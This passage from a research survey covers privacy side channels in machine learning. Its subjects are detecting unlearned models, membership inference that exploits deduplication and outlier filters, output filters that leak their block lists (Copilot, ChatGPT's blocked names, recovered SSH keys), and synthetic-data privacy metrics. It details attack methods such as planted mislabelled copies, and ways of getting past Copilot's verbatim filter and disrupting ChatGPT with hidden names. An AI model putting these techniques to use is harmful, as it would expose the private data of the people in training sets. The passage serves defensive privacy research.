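Another weakness of approximate unlearning is that an outsider may be able to detect it without any earlier version of the model. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, used RMU or NPO to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They then trained a small classifier to tell each unlearned model from its original. The harder tests used only questions unrelated to the removed topics.

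The classifier could identify models unlearned with NPO from the text of their answers alone. It was right at least 99 per cent of the time, even for the smallest model, Zephyr-7B, because NPO had made the answers worse on every subject. RMU was harder to detect from text. Using answers to ordinary general-knowledge questions, the classifier identified the unlearned version of the largest model with 96 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy on Zephyr-7B was 54 per cent, which is close to guessing. With access to the activations just before the model's output, it was almost always right for all four models.

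An attacker may want to train the classifier on one model and use it on another, but this did not always work. Classifiers trained on the activations of three of the models scored between 75 and 99 per cent on the others, while the one trained on Llama-3.1-8B scored between 49 and 58 per cent.

From such a result, the attacker learns that somebody has altered the model, but not what the deleted text was. Attackers can often restore suppressed knowledge with a little fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt, so an attacker choosing among dozens of downloadable models would know which ones are worth the effort. Chen and colleagues also tried to tell whether a given question belonged to the removed subject, and succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

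Some of these traces come from forgetting too much. A model that was never trained on a fact still gives the correct answer some small probability, as one guess among many. The unlearned models in *Compared to What?* gave it far less, and this was the only signal that flagged all of them. In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) found another trace by making small changes to a sentence and measuring the loss each time. The loss varied less for unlearned text than for retained or unrelated text.

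A trace can also point to a particular person. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that identifying the data a developer removed may reveal sensitive training data and the developer's internal policies. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give the example of a clinical assistant trained to unlearn the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient normally but refuses that one, the refusal reveals the link.

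The attacker sees only the text of the answers and has no earlier snapshot of the model, but does have some questions that the developer did not delete. The attacker recombines names and question patterns from these and looks for unusual refusals. Across three models and three unlearning methods, the attack found the right names every time. It reconstructed up to 95 per cent of the deleted questions, with up to 99.7 per cent fewer queries than trying every combination. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the names also appeared in the retained questions and two of the three test collections had only 18 and 34 question patterns. The attack recovers the questions but not the answers, though in the HIV example the question itself contains the private information.

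### Who has an earlier version

The attacks that rebuild text need an earlier version of the model. Open-weight models are the easiest source because people routinely save a snapshot to fine-tune. Publishing the retrained model then gives an attacker access to both versions.

To attack an online service, the attacker needs logits for the passage in question that were saved before the deletion, for instance during a failed extraction attempt. General logs of old conversations are of little use because the logits depend on the prompt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply where a provider keeps its models closed or the attacker saved too little. However, some providers offer an old and a new version side by side. In a *TRACE* test where the attacker saw only the two models' probabilities, the attack still recovered 27.5 per cent of the sentences deleted from TinyLlama,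 about half as many as with access to the parameters. Engineers, platform operators, auditors and participants in federated learning may also have legitimate access to both versions.

Wu and colleagues and *TRACE* both simulated the two releases. A real successor model often differs from its predecessor in design and in much of its data, and neither paper tests a pair that dissimilar.

### Defences and their cost

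Wu and colleagues tested whether new data would hide the deletion by adding unrelated text, on subjects such as law and physics, when retraining Phi-1.5 on the news articles. Even with ten times as much new text as deleted text, which more than doubled the computation needed for training, recovery of the deleted text fell only slightly and stayed well above the rate for the earlier model alone.

Adding random noise to each training step worked better. At high noise levels, the second model gave the attacker almost no advantage, but it also performed barely better on the retained articles than it had before any fine-tuning. Adding noise when training the second model also does not reduce what the first model reveals by itself. To limit that, the developer would have needed to protect the first training run, for example with differential privacy, before anyone asked for a deletion.

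The defences in *TRACE* had a similar trade-off. Adding noise during approximate unlearning roughly halved the similarity between the reconstructed and the real sentences, but the model also forgot the real sentences less thoroughly. Zeroing the smallest 99 per cent of each parameter update barely hindered the attack and almost undid the unlearning. Further training on retained text helped somewhat. Compressing the unlearned model to 4-bit precision, as developers often do to make a model cheaper to run, did not change the number of sentences recovered.

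If the developer never released the weights, keeping the old model and its probabilities private takes far fewer resources and withholds what both reconstruction attacks need. An attacker can still look for odd refusals, which takes only ordinary answers from the current model. Au and colleagues found that the usual measures of successful unlearning did not predict how easily their attack would discover the deleted questions, so a developer would have to test for that separately.

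## Duplicate and outlier filters that expose individual records

Many filters delete a record because it resembles another one. An attacker who can add records to the data can plant one that survives only if the target record is absent, then check whether the finished model learned from it. This works even when the filter runs before training and there is no earlier model for comparison.

Developers remove near-duplicates because data collected from the web contains many copies, and a model is much more likely to memorise an example it sees repeatedly. Duplicates also lengthen training and reinforce biases, as Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) note in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*. The developers of the language models Gopher, LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 and of the image generator DALL-E 2 all removed duplicates. Since attackers can extract what a model has memorised, researchers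 also recommended deduplication as a privacy measure. Removing abnormal examples seemed to help privacy too, because it can catch poisoned records and membership inference works best on outliers.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that such filters can have the opposite effect.

### Planting a copy with the wrong label

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph of a cat is in the training set of an image classifier. The attacker adds the same photograph to the data with the label "truck". The duplicate filter compares images but ignores labels, and it deletes all copies of any image that appears more than once. If the cat photograph was already in the data, the filter deletes both copies. If not, the planted copy stays. The attacker then checks the trained classifier's confidence that the photograph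 shows a truck. Low confidence means the filter deleted the planted copy, so the original must have been in the data.

The wrong label makes the attack much easier than ordinary membership inference. A good classifier recognises most cats whether or not it trained on them, so the answer "cat" is weak evidence that it did. But classifiers rarely give a training example a different label from the one they learned, so one that does not answer "truck" almost certainly never trained on the planted copy.

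Some filters keep one copy from each set of duplicates. The planted copy then survives about half the time even when the target is present, so the attack misses about half of the targets.

### Planted images that resemble only the target

Many filters also remove near-duplicates. The open-source library imagededup computes an embedding for each image and, by default, treats two images as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.9. An attacker would want to plant several near-copies of the target so that the loss of nearly all of them is easy to detect. If the filter keeps one image from each group, this usually doesn't reveal whether the target is in the training set, because the near-copies also resemble one another and the filter would remove most of them either way.

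Debenedetti and colleagues found planted images that avoid this. Suppose that every embedding has length one and that the target's embedding is (1, 0, 0, …). Give the planted images the embeddings

(0.9, √0.19, 0, 0, …), (0.9, 0, √0.19, 0, …), (0.9, 0, 0, √0.19, …)

and so on. Each of them has a similarity of 0.9 with the target, which is enough to count as a duplicate. Any two of them have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is not. The target works like the hub of a wheel and the planted images like the spokes. To turn these embeddings into pictures, the researchers adjusted an image's pixels in 1,000 small steps until its embedding came close to the one they wanted. They also put a small checkerboard in the corner of each planted image to make it easier to memorise.

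They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 250 randomly chosen targets. Each training set contained a random half of the 50,000 photographs, plus the planted images. The table shows the percentage of targets in the training set that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of the targets that were absent. LiRA, the comparison attack in the top row, trains many practice models with and without a record and checks which group the real model resembles.

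| Filter | Attack | Planted images per target | Found, 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Found, 1 false alarm in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | LiRA | 0 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| None | Earlier poisoning attack | 8 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
| Deletes every copy | Filter attack | 1 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| Keeps one exact copy | Filter attack | 1 | 45.6 | 40.9 |
| Keeps one near-duplicate | Filter attack | 8 | 96.0 | 90.4 |

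Deduplication stopped the earlier poisoning attack when the attacker planted several copies, because the copies were identical and the filter removed them regardless of the target. The attack's success rate fell to 0.1 per cent against the filter that keeps one near-duplicate, but the same filter enabled an attack that found nearly every target.

The attacker needs only a rough guess of the filter's threshold. An attacker who assumes 0.9 succeeds if the real threshold is above 0.81 and no higher than 0.9. Even when the guess was off by 2 per cent in either direction, about six planted images survived the filter when the target was absent, and only one when it was present, so varying the threshold at random is a weak defence. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter can plant a single exact copy of the target with the wrong label. This attack identified at least 40 per cent of the targets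 at the stricter setting.

### Finding a missing word in a known document

Developers of language models often delete any passage of a certain length that occurs more than once. Debenedetti and colleagues describe how an attacker could use this to learn a private detail in a document whose other words are known, such as the diagnosis on a standard medical form.

Suppose the filter deletes repeated passages of three words (real filters use longer ones), and the form reads "diagnosis is … and treatment". To test "diabetes", the attacker makes up two nonsense words, A and B, and publishes three strings:

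- A diagnosis is diabetes B
- A is diabetes and B
- A diabetes and treatment B

If the patient's form says "diabetes", it contains the middle three words of each string, so the filter cuts them out and leaves "A B" three times. If the form says something else, nothing repeats, the strings stay whole, and A and B never appear side by side. The attacker publishes a similar set of strings for every possible diagnosis, each set with its own pair of nonsense words, and then measures the trained model's loss on each pair. The pair with the lowest loss probably belongs to the correct diagnosis.

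### Filters against poisoning

Poisoned records tend to resemble one another, so defences against poisoning often look for groups of similar records. These defences can leak information in the same way as duplicate filters. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, reduces the influence of participants whose updates to the shared model are too alike, because they may be one attacker with several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues used it to find out whether an honest target was taking part. Their attacker joined a face-recognition project with different photographs of the person who appeared most often in the target's data. If the target was taking part, the two sets of updates looked alike and FoolsGold suppressed both, so the model improved on the attacker's photographs only when the target was absent. In a small test with five other participants, the attacker guessed correctly 85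 per cent of the time. An attacker who did not exploit the defence managed 67.5 per cent, even with a decision threshold that the researchers had set using the true answers.

Another defence, activation clustering, groups records by how a preliminary model represents them and judges each group by its size. The researchers set the size limit at 11 and planted ten copies of each target, so that the target, if present, would bring its group up to the limit. A group of ten always meant the target was absent. But unrelated images often joined the group, so only 70 per cent of the targets that the attack reported as present really were. How well such an attack works depends heavily on the filter's settings and on the other data.

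A selection step can leak records that the model never trains on. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied models trained only on public images that were chosen for their similarity to private ones. One common method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image and keeps those with the highest scores. An attacker can add a public image that resembles one private image much more than any other private image, and give it an absurd caption such as "ratatouille". The selection is likely to keep this image only if the private image is in the set, and the model then learns to associate the image with the caption.

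When the private set contained 100 satellite photographs, this attack identified 21.4 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. To save computation, the researchers confirmed separately that five planted images leave a detectable trace in a model trained on up to a million images, and then measured only whether the selection kept the planted images. Without noise, an attacker who could see the similarity scores themselves identified 98.4 per cent of private images. Adding noise to the scores to provide differential privacy at ε = 10 cut this to 1.1 per cent, which is about as good as guessing.

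### Why private training loses its guarantee

The guarantee of differentially private training covers only the training step. A filter that runs before that step may let one person's record change many of the records that reach training.

Suppose a developer trains with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, after a filter that deletes every near-duplicate. An attacker has planted 20 images that each resemble the target but not one another. If the target is in the collected data, the filter deletes all 21. If it is absent, the 20 planted images stay. The two training sets now differ in 20 records instead of one, and the bound loosens by a factor of exp(0.5) for each of them:

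exp(0.5)²⁰ = exp(20 × 0.5) = exp(10).

The developer believes that any result is at most about 1.65 times as likely with the target as without it, but the real limit is about 22,000 times. An attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that the target is in the data could become at most 62 per cent sure under the promised bound, but can reach 99.995 per cent under the real one.

This calculation gives the most that could leak, but the actual leak may be smaller. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated it by planting 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image, deduplicating the data and then training 128 models with differential privacy. When the training guaranteed an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, they estimated that the whole system's ε was at least 7.5, 17 or 22 respectively. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that counting an attack's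 successes and failures over 200 models cannot demonstrate an ε much above 4, so the larger estimates must rely on extrapolation. But the guarantee fails however large the leak is, because the proof assumes that one person's record changes only one training example.

A developer can restore the privacy guarantee by building the filter from public data alone, or by adding noise to the filter's decisions. Hu and colleagues instead calculate the privacy loss from an ordinary filter and include it in the total. For a statistic published with a standard type of noise, they show that if one record can determine whether p others are kept, deduplication raises ε to at most ε(1 + p). With p = 20 and ε = 0.5, that is 10.5, which is no better than the simple calculation. The bound is much lower if the developer replaces each near-duplicate with the average of its group instead of deleting it, because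 one person's record can then shift the others only slightly. If near-duplicates lie within 0.1 of one another and no point is more than 1 from the centre, the bound in this example falls to 0.5 × (1 + 0.1 × 20) = 1.5.

These formulas help only if p is small. Hu and colleagues point out that in a dataset arranged like a hub and spokes, one record can determine whether the filter keeps all the others. They regard such datasets as rarely of practical interest, but an attacker who can add records can create one. The developer can guard against this by refusing to publish a result when the data are close to such an arrangement, but must add noise to that decision, or the refusal itself could expose someone's record.

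### Removing the most exposed records

Filtering out outliers can also expose people even when nobody has planted data. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested in *The Privacy Onion Effect* whether a developer can protect a dataset by removing the records that are easiest to identify. They trained 200,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how often LiRA could tell whether each image was in a model's training set. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, many of them atypical or mislabelled, and repeated the experiment with the remaining 45,000.

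At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the attack originally identified 1.5 per cent of all the images, but only 0.1 per cent of the 45,000 that were going to stay. After the others were removed and the model was retrained, the attack identified 0.6 per cent of those 45,000. If each image had a fixed level of risk, the rate would have stayed at 0.1 per cent, making the dataset 15 times safer than before. Instead, the removal exposed some images that had been safe.

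Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Those nearest examples, the support vectors, alone determine the boundary. If one class has the values 1, 2 and 4 and the other has 8 and 9, the boundary is at 6, halfway between 4 and 8, and deleting the 2 would not move it. Removing the two support vectors, 4 and 8, to protect them moves the boundary to 5.5, halfway between 2 and 9. Deleting the 2 would then shift it to 5, so the removal has given that record an influence on the model that it did not have before.

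A neural network has no support vectors, so the researchers tested other explanations for their result. Measurement error was too small to explain it, since two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset was not the cause either, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack's success rate almost unchanged. The researchers also tested whether the outliers had been using up a limited capacity to memorise, but replacing them with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another dataset did not protect the remaining images. The effect also persisted after they removed duplicates from CIFAR-10.

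An image's exposure seems to depend on whether it has similar outliers around it. The researchers chose the ten images whose exposure had risen most, leaving out those with duplicates. Removing all 5,000 outliers raised the attack's accuracy on these ten from 71 to 90 per cent. Removing 25 images, chosen separately for each target as the ones that hid it best, raised it to 82 per cent. The same treatment raised accuracy on ordinary images much less, from 67 to 71 per cent. Duplicates also hide one another. For the five images that became most exposed after deduplication, removing one or two near-copies raised the attack's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, without any attacker planting data.

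The people most at risk may also be the most likely to ask for deletion, and because of the onion effect, granting their requests can expose others. An attacker might even arrange for the deletion of the records that hide a target. A privacy test covers only the dataset on which someone ran it, so if a developer deletes some records and retrains, a person whom the test found to be safe may no longer be safe. This matters for regulation because the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 treat data as anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests which pool results from many records reveal little about any one of them.

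Later work has found similar effects in other settings. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and found that membership inference became more accurate on the remaining records after deletion. Wahdany and colleagues found that removing the most vulnerable private images did not stop the leak from image selection. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) report in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing some people's e-mail addresses from a language model's fine-tuning data and retraining can make the model reproduce other people's addresses. Chance may explain part of this, since they also found that models keep forgetting some addresses and memorising others during training.

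### An outlier filter that keeps the guarantee

Modi and colleagues designed an outlier filter that leaves the differential privacy guarantee intact. At regular intervals during private training, it removes the examples with the highest scores, such as those that would change the model most. Each score depends only on that example and the current model, which already has noise in it, so other examples can affect the score only through the noisy model.

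This rule prevents one record from changing whether many others are removed. Suppose four records have scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the filter removes the top two, leaving 5 and 3. If a record that scores 8 is added, the filter removes 9 and 8, leaving 7, 5 and 3. The two filtered datasets still differ by only one record. Modi and colleagues prove that this always holds, so training with the filter has the same ε as training without it.

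To measure leakage, they trained 400 models on MNIST with a guaranteed ε of 10, half with a blank image added to the training set and half without. Their attack measured an ε of 3.71 without the filter and 0 with it. The filter also lowered accuracy on new digits from 98.6 to 97.9 per cent.

They also tested whether the filter exposed any other record. They trained 1,000 models, half with the blank image, recorded the loss on every ordinary MNIST image, and estimated an ε from each image's losses. None of these estimates came near the blank image's ε without the filter. This is weak evidence against the onion effect. As the paper describes the experiment, the ordinary images were in the data for every model, and only the presence of the blank image varied. The losses on ordinary images can therefore reveal whether the blank image was in the data, but not whether an outsider could tell that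 an ordinary image was. Carlini and colleagues measured this by training on random halves of the dataset. The test also compares the ordinary images with the blank image's ε before filtering, which was the worst case, so an ordinary image could have become more exposed and still have passed.

The filter does not weaken the formal guarantee for the remaining people. But at ε = 10 that guarantee allows the same factor of 22,000 as the broken one in the example above, so their protection in practice depends on how much the model leaks.

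The filter has two other known weaknesses. In one test, Modi and colleagues gave an attacker direct control over how planted records changed the model, which an outsider would not normally have. The attacker planted two groups whose effects cancelled out. Removing one group exposed the other, and the estimated ε for the groups as a whole rose from 4.43 to 27.26. The researchers could not reproduce this by planting ordinary inputs. The filter also removes minorities disproportionately. When the researchers coloured the digits so that 99.5 per cent of each class had one colour, the filter removed every digit of the rarer colour but only about 1 per cent of the rest.

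### What the attacker needs

The attacks on deduplication require the attacker to add data before the filter runs. This is realistic for models trained on material from the web, where anyone can publish a page or an image. An outsider would find it much harder to add a mislabelled scan to a hospital's own records. An attacker who knows of near-duplicates already in the data could use those instead, but could not choose them to give a clear signal. By contrast, Debenedetti and colleagues did not have to add any data when they attacked the filter on answers from GitHub Copilot, a code assistant.

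The attacker also needs a copy of the target image (or all but one word of the target text), query access to the finished model, and enough computing power to train practice models. The model has to learn noticeably from a handful of planted records. Debenedetti and colleagues measured the deduplication attack only on small image classifiers, and it may be weaker on a model trained on billions of examples.

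Simple countermeasures do not work well. Nobody can inspect a very large dataset by hand, and a rule that deletes identical images with conflicting labels is a duplicate filter that leaks information in the same way. Training on a random sample of the data may defeat an attack with one planted copy, but eight near-copies would probably still give a clear enough signal.

Debenedetti and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to keep removing duplicates. Without deduplication, models memorise more, and the leakage possible under private training grows exponentially with the number of copies of a record. Developers who remove duplicates have to include the filter in the privacy calculation. Until they do, the published ε covers only the filtered data.

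## Output filters that reveal the text and names they block

An output filter that works from a list of blocked text or names can leak the list's contents, much as a gap in a training set can leak information. If a system consistently blocks one item but outputs similar ones, that item is probably on the list. An attacker can often discover this by querying the system, without planting data or having an earlier version of the model.

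### Filters against copied text

A language model sometimes memorises a passage and repeats it word for word, so some developers check its output against the training set. A strict filter checks each token before the system shows it, and if the token would complete a run of, say, 20 tokens that also appears in the training data, the system writes the most likely token that does not. GitHub gave Copilot users a looser version in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), they could block any suggestion with 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring differences in spacing.

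Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a strict filter reveals what is in the training set. If the system outputs a given 20-token sequence, that sequence cannot be in the data, because the filter would have blocked it. A missing passage is harder to interpret, since the filter may have blocked it or the model may have been unlikely to write it anyway. Where users can switch the filter off, an attacker can compare the two settings, and a passage that appears only with the filter off is on the filter's block list. Where the filter is permanent, the attacker has to make the passage so likely that only the filter could explain its absence. The researchers found that this can be done reliably with capable models.

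### Dating Copilot's training data

Debenedetti and colleagues used Copilot's filter to estimate when GitHub had last collected the model's training data. They chose tqdm, an open-source progress-bar library, because its programmers change it often and every change has a date. They took a random sample of changes whose code was still in the latest version and tested whether Copilot could write that code with the filter on. It could for every change made after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had probably collected the data that month. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cutoff.

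The test misjudged several earlier changes, as the researchers had expected, because Copilot's filter seemed to look for approximate matches. The test also dates the filter's list rather than the training set. GitHub described the list only as public code in its announcement, so the two could have had different dates, though the agreement with OpenAI's other models makes that less likely.

The researchers got the cutoff date from a commercial product whose filter they could not inspect. The date is harmless and all the code was public, but the same test on a model trained on private documents could show whether a particular document was in the training set.

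### Recovering private keys

To find out whether a filter could reveal text that an attacker doesn't know, the researchers simulated one around GPT-Neo, a family of public language models. Their filter blocked every run of 20 tokens in GPT-Neo's training data. They then added 1,000 OpenSSH private keys, secret files that let the holder log in to other computers, to the filter's list. The keys were not in the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them. The attacker knew only the standard opening line that such files share.

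The attack recovered about 90 per cent of the keys from each of three models. It took an average of 376,000 queries per key with the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, and 344,000 with the largest, which has 2.7 billion. Model size made little difference because the information came from the filter.

An attacker has almost no chance of guessing an entire key at random, but can use the filter to confirm it one piece at a time. Similarly, a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, but someone who can check each digit separately needs at most 40 guesses. Each check against the filter was over 99.9 per cent accurate. With more than 10,000 possible tokens at each step, the remaining errors could still leave about ten wrong candidates, but these soon led to dead ends.

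Debenedetti and colleagues describe this as extracting keys from a public model's training set, although the keys were never in it. The experiment shows what could happen if a developer trained a model on confidential files and built an exact filter from them. A looser filter like Copilot's would probably confirm each piece of a key less reliably, and a provider might notice hundreds of thousands of similar queries from one customer.

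The guarantee of differentially private training does not cover the filter, just as it does not cover deduplication. A single record can determine whether the system can output a passage at all, so no finite ε holds for the whole system unless the developer also makes the filter private.

An exact filter also lets altered copies through. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes how Copilot, despite its filter, wrote out in full a well-known routine for calculating inverse square roots when the code was written as comments. Renaming the variables also got past the filter. In some cases, Copilot's output passed the filter without any attempt to trick the model, when the prompt was text that appears many times on the web.

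Filters on what users send can leak in the same way. Some defences against attacks on image classifiers record everyone's queries and reject any new query that closely resembles an old one. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated such a service with 1,000 images that users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not. By submitting all 2,000, they could tell the two groups apart without error. A rejection exposed another customer's query, which an attacker could not have learned from the model alone.

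### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that it stopped partway through its answer, deleted what it had written and displayed an error message. Users tried other names, pooled their results on social media and within days had a list that also included Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's interface for programmers. The block was therefore probably in the software around the model, which makes it a side channel.

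OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes "does not provide certain information about people to protect their privacy". It later said of Mayer that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and removed the block. The company would not comment on individual cases, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). But OpenAI had confirmed that it had a tool for hiding names, and by calling only one block a mistake, it gave the impression that the others were deliberate.

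Some of the people on the list had complained publicly. Hood, an Australian mayor, learned in 2023 that ChatGPT had named him among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he was the person who had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023), and they gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the claim. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and that Ars Technica journalists ran into the block on his name in mid-2023. Hood never sued, according to 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes, though some reports refer to a lawsuit.

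Turley, an American law professor, wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) adds that he did not sue, that OpenAI never contacted him, and that people who looked him up had been getting an error for more than a year. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained on social media how to use the GDPR to make OpenAI delete its data about him.

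The other names are harder to explain. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who has lectured on the "right to be forgotten", said that he had not asked to be excluded and did not know why his name was blocked. Nobody found a reason for the block on Faber, a television news anchor. A complaint did not always lead to a block. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation, but ChatGPT did not break off when Ars Technica tested his name.

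The error over Mayer prompted the most speculation. Some users suspected a member of the Rothschild family, who denied asking for his name to be removed. Others suggested a theatre historian who had trouble for years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. The historian died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the error.

Ars Technica argued that the filter began with Hood's complaint and that the other names were probably there for similar reasons, but Techdirt considered this speculation. The timing supports the explanation for Hood, and Turley and Scorza had at least given OpenAI a reason to act. For Zittrain and Faber, the only evidence is the block itself. Users could tell from the block that the names were on a list, but they had to guess why. Their guesses drew attention to people who had done nothing, and newspapers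 explaining the block repeated the false accusations it was presumably meant to suppress.

A predictable block also gives outsiders a way to disrupt the service. Ars Technica reports that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, which made ChatGPT stop for no obvious reason. A website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages. The block also affects people who share a blocked name. For example, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list.

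### Exact blocks and vague ones

To hide what is on the list, a designer could make the filter block other things too. Suppose a chatbot blocks five names, and users try those five and 100,000 others. If it blocks nothing else, every refusal identifies a name on the list. If it also blocks one in 100 of the other names, users will find about 1,005 blocked names, and the chance that any one of them is on the list is about 0.5 per cent. The chatbot has to block the same extra names every time, because if it chose new ones for each query, users could ask again and see which names never got through.

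This protects people only if nobody already suspects them. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a mayor asked for removal will be about 99 per cent sure after the service refuses to answer. It also stops the service from handling a thousand people's names and may cast suspicion on those people, as the mistaken block did for David Mayer.

Designers can instead block an entire category, so that a refusal reveals little about any one person. Moon (2026) reported such a restriction in July 2026, covering both living and dead authors, in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*. An author who gets this refusal cannot conclude that a particular colleague complained. But a wider category also blocks more legitimate requests and makes the system harder for users to predict.

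*CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of copyright defences, weighs how well a defence stops a model from continuing a passage from a protected book or closely retelling its story against whether the model can still answer factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is. A defence that refuses all such questions is no more usable than one that lets the text through. A filter could do well on both measures and still confirm, through its refusals, exactly which books are on its list.

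Debenedetti and colleagues suggest adding randomness to filters that compare users' queries. Such a filter could reject a query only after a random number of similar ones, so a rejection would no longer prove that a particular person had sent a similar query. They did not test this, and they describe differential privacy for entire systems that include filters as an open problem.

Correcting the model would remove the need for a block, but people who complain often get suppression instead. In Society for Computers and Law's *When a Client Asks You to Correct What AI Says About Them*, a reputation manager explains that OpenAI's privacy portal removes personal data from ChatGPT's responses without correcting the underlying material. Other providers' forms often produce a temporary block on one phrasing, and a new prompt can bring the claim back. The privacy group Noyb is seeking a more thorough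 remedy for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murdering two of his children. According to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*, Noyb has asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it could search the internet, but Noyb says the false information is still in the system.

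### How Copilot's filter changed

GitHub has made its filter less revealing by checking suggestions against code that anyone can look up. GitHub (2023) announced an index of all the public code on its site and let developers choose whether to block a match or see where it came from. In 2026, individual subscribers can still choose either setting, while organisations choose for their members. Some Copilot products can't block matches and show references instead, according to GitHub's instructions.

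According to GitHub's documentation, fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions typically match code in the index. The index covers public repositories whether or not a model trained on them, so a match no longer shows what was in the training set. GitHub updates the index every few months, and repeating the tqdm test today would show roughly when it last did so.

The index can reveal code that its owner has deleted. If a programmer publishes a password by mistake and removes it the next day, but GitHub has updated the index in between, a match could confirm the password until the next update. Private repositories are not in the index, so the filter cannot expose their contents in this way.

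## Synthetic data that shows where near-copies were removed

A hospital that wants to share patient records without exposing anyone can train a model on them and publish artificial records instead. The model learns how the columns vary together, such as how often patients of a certain age have a certain diagnosis, and can then generate any number of new rows. Researchers can already get synthetic versions of health data from the United States, Britain, France and Israel (Pilgram, Dankar et al., *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, 2025).

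No synthetic row should correspond to a real person, but a model that has memorised a patient's record can generate a row almost identical to it. Many companies therefore compare the generated rows with the real ones, and some delete any that are too similar. This filter runs after training, but like the duplicate filters used before training, it can expose records, because it leaves gaps in the synthetic data around the people it should protect.

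### Five similarity checks

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, surveyed twelve companies that sell synthetic data and found that they mainly used five checks. Three are metrics, which pass or fail a whole dataset, and two are filters, which delete individual rows. For the metrics, the company holds out some real records from training. The synthetic dataset passes if its rows are no closer to the training records than the held-out records are.

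| Check | How it works | Companies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical match share | Counts exact copies of training records, and passes if the holdout has at least as large a share | DataCebo, MOSTLY AI, Syntegra, Syntho, YData |
| Distance to closest record | Measures how far each row is from the nearest training record | Hazy, MOSTLY AI, Statice, Syntegra, Syntho, Tonic, YData |
| Nearest-neighbour distance ratio | Divides the distance to the nearest training record by the distance to the second nearest | Aindo, MOSTLY AI, Syntho |
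| Similarity filter | Deletes rows that are identical or very close to a training record | Gretel, Replica Analytics, Synthesized |
| Outlier filter | Deletes rows that are outliers compared with the training data | Gretel |

For a table of categorical data, the distance between two rows is usually the number of columns in which they differ. The two distance metrics compare the synthetic rows with the holdout at the fifth percentile, the value that only the closest 5 per cent of rows fall below. If this is 3 columns for the synthetic rows and 2 for the holdout, the synthetic data passes.

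Eleven of the twelve companies claimed that their synthetic data complied with laws such as the GDPR, and five of the twelve did not offer differentially private training. Gretel recommended both of its filters to customers whose data scored too low on privacy.

A dataset can pass all three metrics and still expose people. If a company published the holdout as synthetic data, the data would pass because its distances would be identical to the holdout's. Ganev and De Cristofaro also constructed a dataset that contained every outlier in a training set, each moved slightly, along with thousands of copies of one ordinary point. The outliers made up about 2 per cent of the rows, so the fifth-percentile distance came from the copies and the dataset passed.

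### Empty patches around real records

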